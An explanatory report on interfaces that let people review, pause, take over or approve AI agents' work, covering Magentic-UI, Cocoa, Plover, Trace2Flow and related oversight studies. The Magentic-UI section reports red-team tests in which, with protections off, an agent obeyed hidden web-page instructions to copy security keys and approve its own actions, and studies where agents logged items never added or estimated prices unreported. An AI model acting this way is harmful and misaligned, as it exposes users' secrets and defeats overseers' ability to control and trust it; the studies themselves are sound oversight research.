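# Interfaces that show users where they can step in while an AI tool works

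## The stages of an AI tool's work at which a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a terminal, a text window for typing commands. An agent may open twenty pages, fill in two forms and spend money before its user checks the work, whereas a chatbot's user can read an answer before acting on it. Designers therefore give agents intervention points, which are moments when the interface lets a person review, change, stop or take over what the agent does. For example, a pause button or a request to confirm a payment creates an intervention point.

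A point at which a person can step in helps only people who can use it. Usability is how well particular people can reach their goals with an interface, accurately and without wasted effort or annoyance. Accessibility is how well people with disabilities can perceive, understand and operate it. Someone who works by keyboard alone can't use a stop button that responds only to a mouse click, though most people may find it easy to use.

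### One purchase, five stages

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday afternoon. The work has five stages, and she sees something different at each.

A user can step in during set-up, before the task begins. She decides which websites the agent may open, whether it may use her stored bank card and how much it may spend, say £50. She makes these choices on a settings page or in a file of standing instructions, without seeing any details of the particular task, so she has to guess what might go wrong.

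The agent then drafts a plan to open the museum's own site, look up the Saturday slots, pick the cheapest one after one o'clock, and pay. The user can strike out a step or add that one of the visitors is a student. This is called co-planning, in which the user and the agent write or edit the plan together before the work starts.

During execution, while the agent clicks through pages, the user can watch the browser or read the trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. The user can pause the agent or type a correction. The user can also take over, which means controlling the browser directly (to log in, for instance), and later hand control back.

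Paying for the tickets is the consequential action, so a careful agent first stops and shows a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse a particular action before the agent takes it. To decide, the user needs the date, time, number of tickets, total price and refund terms.

The result is a confirmation email and a finished trace, which she can check against what she wanted. If the date is wrong and the museum gives no refunds, checking will only help her when she books again.

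At the fourth stage, it matters whether the tool asks before or after it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that an agent that asks only after committing an irreversible action is notifying the user rather than giving them control. The paper also points out that each position a person can occupy comes with its own information, delay and workload, so "human in the loop" cannot be a single safeguard that a product either has or lacks.

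People who use agents at work spread their attention over similar stages. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight: control before the task, co-planning, monitoring during the work, and review afterwards. These match set-up, plan, execution and result. The consequential action has no category of its own, perhaps because programmers can usually undo changes to code. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, and the researchers treat the sequence as a way of organizing the answers.

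The developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers split tasks into small pieces, so each run was short and a glance was enough. That explanation would not apply to an agent left alone for hours.

Nobody can approve everything an agent does, so designers have to choose where it stops. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns. An agent can pause before every potentially consequential action, act first and show the result for inspection before continuing, or escalate a case to a human when a warning signal passes a threshold, such as when the price is above the limit or confidence about the date is low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined intervention points, matched to the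 risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. By that standard, the ticket agent should read opening hours without asking but stop for a person's decision before it pays.

### Stages and functions

An older scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), instead divides automation into four functions that a machine can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each one to a different extent. In the ticket purchase, the agent acquires information when it reads the museum's calendar, analyses it when it compares slots, decides when it chooses half past two, and acts when it pays.

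A stage is a period of time that can contain several functions, or kinds of work. For example, an agent may search, compare and choose while it is still drafting a plan.

The distinction is useful because a prompt at one function may hide an error in another. Suppose the agent took the opening hours from last year's page. The payment prompt correctly shows two tickets, Saturday, £44, but not where the hours came from, so the user approves the action without noticing that the information behind it is wrong. A link to the source page beside the date would give her a chance to catch the mistake.

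### Gates and switches

The human role is usually described as either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. Human-in-the-loop means that a person must act before the work can continue. Human-on-the-loop means that a person watches the system over time and steps in when needed.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture of a loop with a causal test of whether the system would produce its output if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would but the person could have prevented or changed the output. On the well-known scale of levels of automation, the line between gate and switch falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this step, which appears on the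 scale as one more increment, changes the human's role in kind.

A gate and a switch can look nearly identical on a screen. A payment prompt is a gate if it waits for the user's answer, and a switch if it counts down twenty seconds and then buys the tickets unless the user presses cancel. The countdown is harder on some users than on others. Someone using a screen reader, software that turns an interface into speech or braille one element at a time, may still be listening to the price when the time runs out.

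One person can hold both roles in the same task. Someone using an agent to buy tickets can stop it while it browses and must approve the payment before it goes through. Baum and Laux's definition of on-the-loop involvement also includes setting rules in advance, which the person can later revise, and periodically reviewing the work afterwards. Their scheme therefore covers the set-up and result stages as well.

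None of this guarantees that the person controls anything. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that placing a human in, on or next to the loop tells readers little about who controls what. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) hold that an approval given out of routine provides no oversight. The tool still can't proceed without the click, but the person clicks without making a judgment.

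Routine approval can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. This behavior differs from over-trust, the attitude of trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Users can also trust a system too little, and a user who checks every click a good agent makes saves little or no effort compared with doing the task herself.

### Intervenability

Much of the thinking about how to design the switch goes back to *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017). Schmidt and Herrmann started from automated systems such as self-parking cars, which run for long periods without needing a person. They thought it unrealistic and pointless to monitor such systems continuously while everything goes as expected. In their view, people need a way to divert the system from its preset behaviour when an exception comes up, and an unobtrusive sign that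 they can.

Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, says a system has intervenability if its interface brings together the ways of observing and acting that a successful intervention requires. He defines an intervention as always temporary. The automation resumes after a certain time or event, and the user can tell that it has.

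He contrasts an intervention button with an emergency stop, and his best example is the brake assistant in trucks. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close ahead of a truck and trigger braking that the driver does not want. Some drivers switch the assistant off and then forget to switch it back on, which raises the risk of a crash. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset period, then restore it and signal that it was back on. An emergency stop ends the process and may force a slow restart, so people hesitate to use it and let a doubtful process continue.

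Intervention also differs from permanent reconfiguration. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it changes only one cup, so that the next person finds the machine as expected. If it changes every cup from then on, it reconfigures the machine for the whole office. Interventions can still lead to reconfiguration, because the preset amount is wrong if nearly everyone turns the knob the same way.

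Ending the ticket agent's session and losing the half-finished booking is an emergency stop. Raising the standing limit from £50 to £60 is reconfiguration, and allowing £60 for this purchase only is an intervention. Most of what a user does at set-up is therefore not an intervention in Herrmann's sense, although it is covered by the broader term "intervention point".

He ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take. The examples in the last column apply his levels to the ticket purchase.

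| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | With the ticket agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process and lets it resume | A driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Pause while a friend confirms the day |
| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while, or changes a single decision | A driver steers past a construction site | Pick the time slot by hand, then hand back |
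| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present case | A passenger has the car go slower through scenic country | Allow £60 for this purchase |
| 4 | Changes something to find out what happens | A route planner avoids one road at rush hour to see whether transport gets faster | Have the agent try Sunday and compare prices before buying |
| 5 | Changes a rule for a limited period ahead | A householder reduces garden watering for some days | No bookings before noon while relatives are visiting |
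| 6 | Influences several linked processes, with an eye to side effects | A householder delays several power-hungry appliances until the sun is back | Hold the museum, train and restaurant bookings together, knowing the fare may rise |

The ranking depends on how much planning an intervention needs and how long its effects take to appear. Someone who pauses the tool only has to decide when to resume. Changing a threshold requires predicting what the new value will do, and at level 6 the person has to predict effects on processes she is not looking at.

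Herrmann's scale leaves out the effort of operating the controls. It places taking over low, at level 2, because a practised driver steers by habit. But a blind user who takes over an unfamiliar booking site has to find the calendar, the slots and the basket one element at a time, and may well find it easier to type a new spending limit, which is level 3. The order of difficulty can therefore differ from person to person, and an interface that offers only takeover may leave some users with the option that is hardest for them.

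### What an intervention interface needs

Herrmann lists several requirements, most of which come from general rules for interface design. A person needs information to decide whether and how to intervene and to judge what the effects might be, and she should not have to remember the system's earlier state. In the ticket case, the slots the agent has already rejected should be on the screen when she takes over.

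Everyone affected by an intervention must be able to tell when it begins and ends, and who controls what at every moment. If two people share an account and one has paused the agent, the other should be able to see that. The controls must be as quick to reach as an emergency stop, and the person must be able to end an intervention quickly and reverse its effects. Purchases are hard to reverse. If the museum refuses refunds, a button shown after payment can't undo the purchase, so the safeguard has to come before payment.

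Herrmann also wants a record of interventions and their effects, preferably with a comment explaining why people stepped in, so that they can later judge whether they were right to do so and whether the system needs a lasting change. Two further requirements are that the interface offer whichever of the six levels suit the domain and that it let people address sensing, deciding and acting separately. For example, the driver of a self-parking car benefits from knowing whether a camera is dirty or the software has misread a clear picture.

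None of the requirements mentions disability. "Quick to reach" has no fixed meaning until a designer says for whom, and with what equipment.

Herrmann acknowledges that his proposal has an empirical gap. He derived the six levels by analysis, using a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and ran no experiments to check their order. He also knew of no empirical studies from which to derive the requirements. He found isolated features, such as the party button on a heating system, but no complete intervention interface to test. Laboratory studies are also difficult because people intervene to deal with exceptional problems, which experimenters cannot easily anticipate or reproduce. The levels are best treated as a checklist of things a person might want to do, and their ranking as a hypothesis.

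Schmidt and Herrmann asked for feedback on the impact of an intervention, and a field study by Faas and colleagues shows what happens without it. For three months they followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students and wrote feedback on its answers. The tutors' feedback went into the model only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality first. The researchers then changed the interface, and a filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can give users a sense of impact when their interventions are not linked to the system's behaviour. The sample is tiny, but the reasoning would also apply to an agent that accepts a correction and ignores it.

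### Bainbridge's argument

Even a well-designed control is designed for a person who knows what to do with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt that operators will know. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator is typically left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

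An operator takes over when something has already gone wrong. The situation calls for unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. But an operator who has spent months watching the process has had no practice controlling it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator may make the process swing around its target value, then struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or his own misjudged correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

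The operator also doesn't know the current state of the plant and needs time to work it out. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately has to do so with minimal information.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

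How far the problems of taking over an automated industrial process apply to AI agents depends on the task. A user buying museum tickets doesn't need a simulator to keep up the skill, and a web page, unlike a chemical reactor, usually gives them time to think. But a user who takes over halfway still doesn't know the current state, such as which dates the agent has ruled out, what is in the basket or how long the site will hold the booking.

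Distance from the work also affects professionals. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they understood code less well when an agent had written it. One who wanted to change something as small as a font size first spent quite a bit of time working out the code.

According to Bainbridge, operators stop monitoring effectively after a long spell of acceptable performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is reasonable on grounds of cost and would spare people many pointless prompts, but if Bainbridge is right, the few approvals that remain will reach a person who is less ready for them.

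*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people rely less on watching an agent work and put most of their effort into setting rules and escalation conditions before the run and inspecting it afterward. The paper draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Monitoring is the hardest of these to sustain, and with an agent it also defeats the purpose of delegating.

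An agent that halts when the price passes the limit follows Bainbridge's earlier advice for industrial plants, which was to let the system shut itself down where shutting down is simple and cheap. Somebody still has to set the limit, however, and the developers in the interviews differed widely in how much they configured their agents. Some spent a lot of time on it and even listed things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had hardly touched the settings.

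## Magentic-UI, a browsing agent with controls at every stage

Magentic-UI is an experimental web agent that Microsoft Research released as open-source software in May 2025 to help researchers study how people oversee agents. Users can step in at all five workflow stages. Researchers have since observed people using it and counted the errors those users missed.

### From request to answer

The window has a panel listing the user's tasks on the left, her conversation with the agent in the middle, and a live view of the agent's browser on the right. The browser runs in a sealed-off environment and starts without any of her logins.

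At set-up, the user can list the websites that the agent may open without asking. She can also choose how often the agent needs her approval, up to approving every click, according to Microsoft Research's launch post, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*.

She then types a request. If it is unclear, the agent asks a question. Otherwise it drafts a plan, a list of steps in ordinary sentences. She can add, delete or reword steps, or type a comment to get a new draft, and the agent doesn't start until she accepts the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. This user's request was clear, so the agent had no reason to ask a question, and she could correct the plan only because she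 saw it.

Even after the user accepts a plan, the agent still decides much of what it does. Mozannar and colleagues used four sets of test tasks, and on three of them the median plan had two steps. The agent can take many actions within a step, and they found that it often did more than the step described. In Magentic-UI the plan is one of several controls, whereas Cocoa and some other systems build the whole interface around an editable plan.

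While the agent works, a progress bar tracks its steps. Each step has a banner that opens to show the agent's actions and closes when the step ends. The user can pause the agent, type a correction, or take control immediately by clicking in the live browser. The interface then displays a message saying that she is in control and asking her to let the agent know about any changes. This meets Herrmann's requirement that people can tell who controls what, but the user has to remember and describe what she did. If the plan stops working, for instance because a website is down, the agent drafts another and asks her to approve it.

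She can run several tasks in parallel, and a red dot beside a task means it needs her input. When a task ends, she gets a written answer, any files the agent made, and the trace. She can ask follow-up questions, and any that require new work start another round of planning. She can also have the agent save what it did as a plan for next time. In preliminary tests, Microsoft Research found that recalling a saved plan could be about three times as fast as generating a new one.

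### How the agent decides when to ask

Magentic-UI interrupts its user either for help or for permission, and it has a separate mechanism for each.

A lead program called the Orchestrator assigns the steps of the plan to specialised agents that browse, write code or handle files. It treats the user as another member of this team, and it assigns each step using short written descriptions of the members. According to the user's description, the user can solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) and clarify the task, but the Orchestrator should do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help.

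A few sentences of English set the threshold for when Magentic-UI interrupts the user. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording by trying the system out, as they had no data on when an interruption is the right choice and so couldn't tune the wording against it.

Before the agent takes any action, a component called ActionGuard checks whether it needs the user's permission. Developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible, so the user gets a permission prompt. Scrolling is labeled never irreversible, so it goes ahead without one. Clicking a button is labeled maybe irreversible, since one click might open a menu and another might place an order. A second language model therefore assesses whether each particular click should prompt the user.

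That second model is the weak point of the design. If it wrongly allows a click, the user sees no approval prompt, and she will find out only afterwards unless she is watching the browser.

The team also attacked its own system in 24 scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None of the attacks worked against the default configuration. When the researchers switched off the protections in an experimental version, the agent followed hidden instructions to copy private security keys, and even to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. A permission prompt protects the user only if the agent can't answer it, so the prompts depend partly on the sealed-off browser.

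### Simulated users and real ones

Mozannar and colleagues first tested whether human involvement improves the results by using a language model to simulate the user. They ran 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require browsing, reading files and writing code. Magentic-UI completed 30.3 percent of the tasks alone, 51.9 percent with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task, and 42.6 percent with a simulated user that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model. People working on their own score about 92 percent on GAIA.

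The agent asked the better-informed simulated user for help in only 10 percent of tasks, too few to explain a gain of almost 22 percentage points. Much of the gain must have come from the simulated user's unprompted comments on the plan, or from a rule that the simulated user supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to, which happened in 18 percent of tasks. The simulated user therefore helped more than the 10 percent figure suggests. The experiment also shows little about whether people would stay attentive, since a language model reads the fortieth plan as carefully as the first. And the agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that current ones far outperform, so the size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to newer models.

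Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once. They gave it 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire with an average score of about 68. Eleven did not find it unnecessarily complex, but only five said they would like to use it frequently.

They disagreed about the permission prompts. Six saw no need for the agent to ask before adding an item to a shopping basket, which they could easily undo. Two preferred more prompts than necessary so that they wouldn't miss anything important. Several said the agent should ask before making a payment. Three were irritated that they had to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. Unnecessary prompts like these can cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they must approve many similar requests. Four people also wanted an option, besides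 approving or rejecting, to tell the agent what to do instead.

Typed corrections were less reliable than the buttons. Some participants changed the plan partway through, but the agent carried on as before. Others came back to a task, saw that an earlier step had gone wrong, and wanted to fix it and rerun from there, which the interface did not allow.

Microsoft has since replaced Magentic-UI with MagenticLite, which runs on small models. The main project page, Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, now presents the successor and points to a separate branch for the original. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, the successor still shows its actions, lets users take over, and asks for approval at critical points such as payments and logins. The developers adjusted those points so that they no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. MagenticLite also plans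 step by step, which probably gives users less to edit at the start. In a demonstration by Behl, Shi and Mozannar in *MagenticLite*, the agent works in the background until it needs to send an email, then calls the user back to take over the browser and log in.

### Errors that people missed

People want to leave an agent running and come back later, so it matters how well they can check its finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

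The earliest of the three appears to cover the same sessions as the twelve-person trial above, because the tasks and many of the quotations match. It therefore isn't independent evidence about the interface, but it adds a count of how often the person and agent together got the task right.

One of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to a shopping basket went wrong. The agent's log listed three added items when the basket held only two, and the participant believed the log. Five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site went wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was already visible.

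The hardest task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's own website.

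The aquarium's ticket prices vary by day and are lower for Washington residents. The researchers graded leniently, accepting whatever default the agent chose unless the participant had asked for something else. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state.

Participants could in principle inspect all of this, because Magentic-UI records its actions and keeps screenshots. However, most found the record too wordy or repetitive. Several looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd, so an estimated ticket price that looked normal would not prompt them to check.

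### Three ways to summarise a run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed the answer's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions below them, for example that a family buying museum passes would not bring guests. The researchers made the summaries by hand from real runs and kept the full trace available beside them.

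Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier sessions, judged whether finished answers were correct. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

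People did best with the specification, but it also took them longest. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier errors, and a difference of six verdicts is too small to rule that out. Preferences also varied, with nearly every format ranked first by someone and last by someone else. On average, people liked the original trace least, but the eight who were asked which format would best help them check an answer rated it highest because it had the most detail.

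The list of assumptions was popular, and it shows users what a record of actions tends to hide. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington and that visitors to the Seattle Aquarium did not. The museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires residents to tick a box, and the agent took the easier path each time. A log of its clicks doesn't show a box it never ticked, so someone has to state the assumption in words.

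### Why a reasonable process misled reviewers

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

An agent can choose the right steps and carry one of them out badly. A careful person would open the aquarium's prices, find the costs of a day ticket and a pass, multiply and subtract. The agent followed the same outline in the runs where it made up the youth price. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the outline whether the answer is right. Yet the outline feels like evidence, because she has checked it and found nothing wrong. A summary that leaves out the details of each step makes this worse, because the mistake was in those details.

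Looking at a flowchart of the agent's process helps users spot a missing step, because the omission changes the chart's shape. One participant had a flow for finding hikes that parents recommended, and she saw from the flowchart that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children.

Supporting evidence misled people in much the same way. Some accepted a wrong answer because a screenshot accompanied every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly even though they hadn't opened all the screenshots.

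### A faster review with more misplaced confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not tell, or a red cross if the agent had found it contradicted. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant line of the trace and highlighted the relevant part of the screenshot.

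Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks each, four with the new interface and four with a close copy of the old one. Half the agent's answers were wrong. One gave the saving on passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art as $195 when it was $265. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary:

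g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the typical spread of results around their average. J is slightly less than 1 and corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7 gives −0.67, and multiplying by J gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, regardless of sign. The minus sign here means that participants took less time with the new interface.

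| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all verdicts that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old interface and the same number with the new one. The small rise in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old interface. The new design helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but their confidence about the 11 they missed rose from a little under "moderately confident" to nearly "quite confident" on the researchers' scale.

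The ticks may be partly to blame. One participant said that a tick looks like complete certainty, but the researchers placed the ticks according to the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. A product that generated such a checklist from the same trace could make the same mistake.

Twelve participants are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and for accuracy it runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not speed people up at all, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The ranges for time and confidence are probably less exact than they look, because they come from a formula for separate groups, although the same twelve people supplied the data for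 both conditions. Reliably detecting a true effect of 0.18 would take roughly 240 participants on the usual assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the study's low statistical power.

A sample of twelve is better at showing that something happens, and how, than at measuring how often. The participants used agents, knew they were looking for errors, and had the web open, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Many redid parts of the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, and several said they wouldn't take such trouble in everyday life. Ordinary users probably miss more errors.

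### A finished run as a workflow

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a prototype that converts the trace of a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or writing to a spreadsheet, and the lines show which data passes from one to the next. Reviewers can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, change its settings, and rerun that box or the whole graph.

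The conversion has three stages. The software first matches the agent's recorded actions to a catalogue of known operations and keeps an example of each one's output. A language model then works out how the operations fit together. A compiler turns the result into a working graph and checks that every connection makes sense. If any connection doesn't, there is one more attempt.

Twenty people aged 18 to 32, all of whom used agents at least weekly, reviewed runs with and without the graph. Without it, they had only the chat, a progress list and the output. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. They also remembered more of what the agent had done when they had the graph.

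The graph helped more with some errors than with others. In one task, the prompt mixed up two groups of news articles, sending the relevant ones to a spreadsheet and the rest to a chat channel. Five of six people caught this with the graph, where they could follow each group to its destination, and one of six without it. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe. Three of six people caught that with the graph and two of six without it. The graph correctly included a box for screening candidates, but didn't show the mistake made within that step.

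This fits the earlier finding about reasonable processes, and it helps explain why a graph did well here when the flowchart had done badly. Two of the four errors that Wu and colleagues chose changed the graph's layout. The graph's boxes also held the actual data and could be rerun, while the flowchart's boxes led to screenshots.

In both sessions where people looked only at the graph, they reached the wrong verdict, as did nine of the ten people who looked only at the output. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. But people chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to compare sources.

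Every run that people reviewed in this study contained an error, a problem the Magentic-UI experiments avoided. Someone who distrusted every run would have scored full marks, so Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the graph makes people better at telling good work from bad or just more suspicious.

Participants then used either the graph or the old prompt to do a similar task, such as screening the same candidates for a different job. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine participants preferred adapting the graph, six preferred editing the prompt, and five said it depended. People who had built automated workflows before mostly liked the graph, and some of the others hesitated to delete boxes they didn't understand.

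### Who took part

None of these papers reports including a disabled participant. The Magentic-UI participants also differed from the public in that they were technology workers who had used agents before.

Disability came up once, when a participant who preferred the visual elements said that text might be more useful to people who are blind or have low vision. Most of the other suggestions were for flow diagrams, labels drawn on the screenshots, and less text. Removing the text would make the trace worse for anyone using a screen reader. The graph in Trace2Flow raises a similar problem. One person caught an error because he could see two branches where there should have been three. A blind reviewer would need the same information in words, for example as a list of where the results went.

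Takeover may be the hardest control to make accessible. Microsoft Research's diagram of MagenticLite shows the live browser reaching the user through noVNC, a tool that sends a remote screen as a moving picture. A sighted user can click on the picture to log in to her email, but a screen reader can't detect headings, fields or buttons in it. Unless Microsoft provides these another way, a blind user can't find the password box when the agent asks her to type a password.

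## Cocoa, Plover and Waypoint, which let users edit the plan

Cocoa, Plover and Waypoint are also research systems, but unlike Magentic-UI, they make the plan the user's main control. Cocoa is for scientists exploring the literature, Plover for people automating work in desktop programs and browsers, and Waypoint for software developers.

Approving an agent's plan may be an easy way to oversee it, because a plan is much shorter than the work it describes. Its effectiveness depends on how well people read plans and how closely agents follow them.

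### Cocoa: who does each step

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an AI agent inside the long document where researchers often keep their project notes. In the paper's example, a user named Nora has written down a question about new ways for AI agents to ask people for feedback. She highlights the question, and the agent offers several plans. She picks one, and it becomes a bulleted list in her notes that she can edit like any other text. She can use a toggle to assign each step to herself or the agent. She gives the agent the literature searches and chooses a few starting papers herself.

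Nora presses "Run all". A symbol beside each step shows its state: a bullet if it hasn't started, a spinner while it runs, a question mark if it needs her input, and a tick when it is done. The agent lists some topics in step 1, then stops at step 2, which is assigned to her, and Cocoa highlights that step in orange. She opens a sidebar and adds papers, including some a colleague had recommended, and the agent continues from her list. When a search returns papers she thinks are irrelevant, she deletes them before the next step uses them. Later she dislikes the agent's account of the papers' common themes, so she reassigns that step to herself and reads the papers.

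A step assigned to the user is what Baum and Laux call a gate. Nora placed this one herself before the run began, whereas in Magentic-UI the agent decides when to ask the user.

Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, mostly computer scientists, used Cocoa on one unfinished question from their own work and an ordinary chat window with the same agent on another. When asked whether they could easily steer the system towards something helpful, they gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 and the chat 3. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly (4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for the chat), and ratings for usefulness were equal. They spent 34 percent of the session just looking at output with Cocoa, compared with 54 percent with the chat. The share of the session they spent changing what the agent had produced was five times as large with Cocoa.

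Participants still left most of each plan as the agent had written it, making 28 edits and 15 reassignments across 86 completed steps. Most of the reassignments moved steps from the user to the agent. Cocoa gave users some of the harder thinking by default, and most participants handed it to the agent. Some wanted to see what the agent would do, and one said there wasn't time to do the steps properly.

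Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, developing arguments and working out what was new about an idea. Feng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity and having more time. They give no counts for the week, and the seven were volunteers, so the change is plausible but its size is hard to estimate. Neither study tested whether people noticed when a plan was wrong.

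### Plover: what state the plan is in

Changing a plan during a run creates a new source of confusion, because users may not know whether the list on the screen is the plan the agent is following or one it is only suggesting. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from a test of an early prototype with six people. One participant thought a panel showing a replacement plan was listing additions to the current one. Another found the two versions hard to compare because the step numbers differed.

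The status bar in the redesigned Plover shows the agent's state (planning, replanning, executing, paused, failed, or waiting for the user) separately from the plan's state (draft, proposal or locked). A plan locks when the user approves it for execution, and a later revision appears as a proposal. The separation matters most when the agent has stopped, because the plan's state shows whether work can resume as approved or the user must first decide on a proposal.

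Venkatesan and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong with ordinary agents using the example of a compliance analyst who has to copy figures from a spreadsheet and a PDF into a long form on an old reporting website. With Plover, she would type her request, read the draft plan, correct a step and approve it. The agent would then work from screenshots, clicking and typing as a person would. If it typed a figure into the wrong field, she could pause it, circle the right field on the screenshot and add a few words. Plover would turn this into a proposal, which she could compare side by side with the current plan, and the agent would continue once she approved.

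A rule protects the work already done. Plover treats the plan at time *t* as a pair:

P(t) = (C(t), U(t))

C is the list of completed steps and U is the list of pending ones. A revision may change U but not C, so C(t+1) = C(t), and the analyst keeps the pages the agent has already filled in. However, if the mistaken entry already counts as completed, it stays in the history, and the new pending steps must include a step to correct it.

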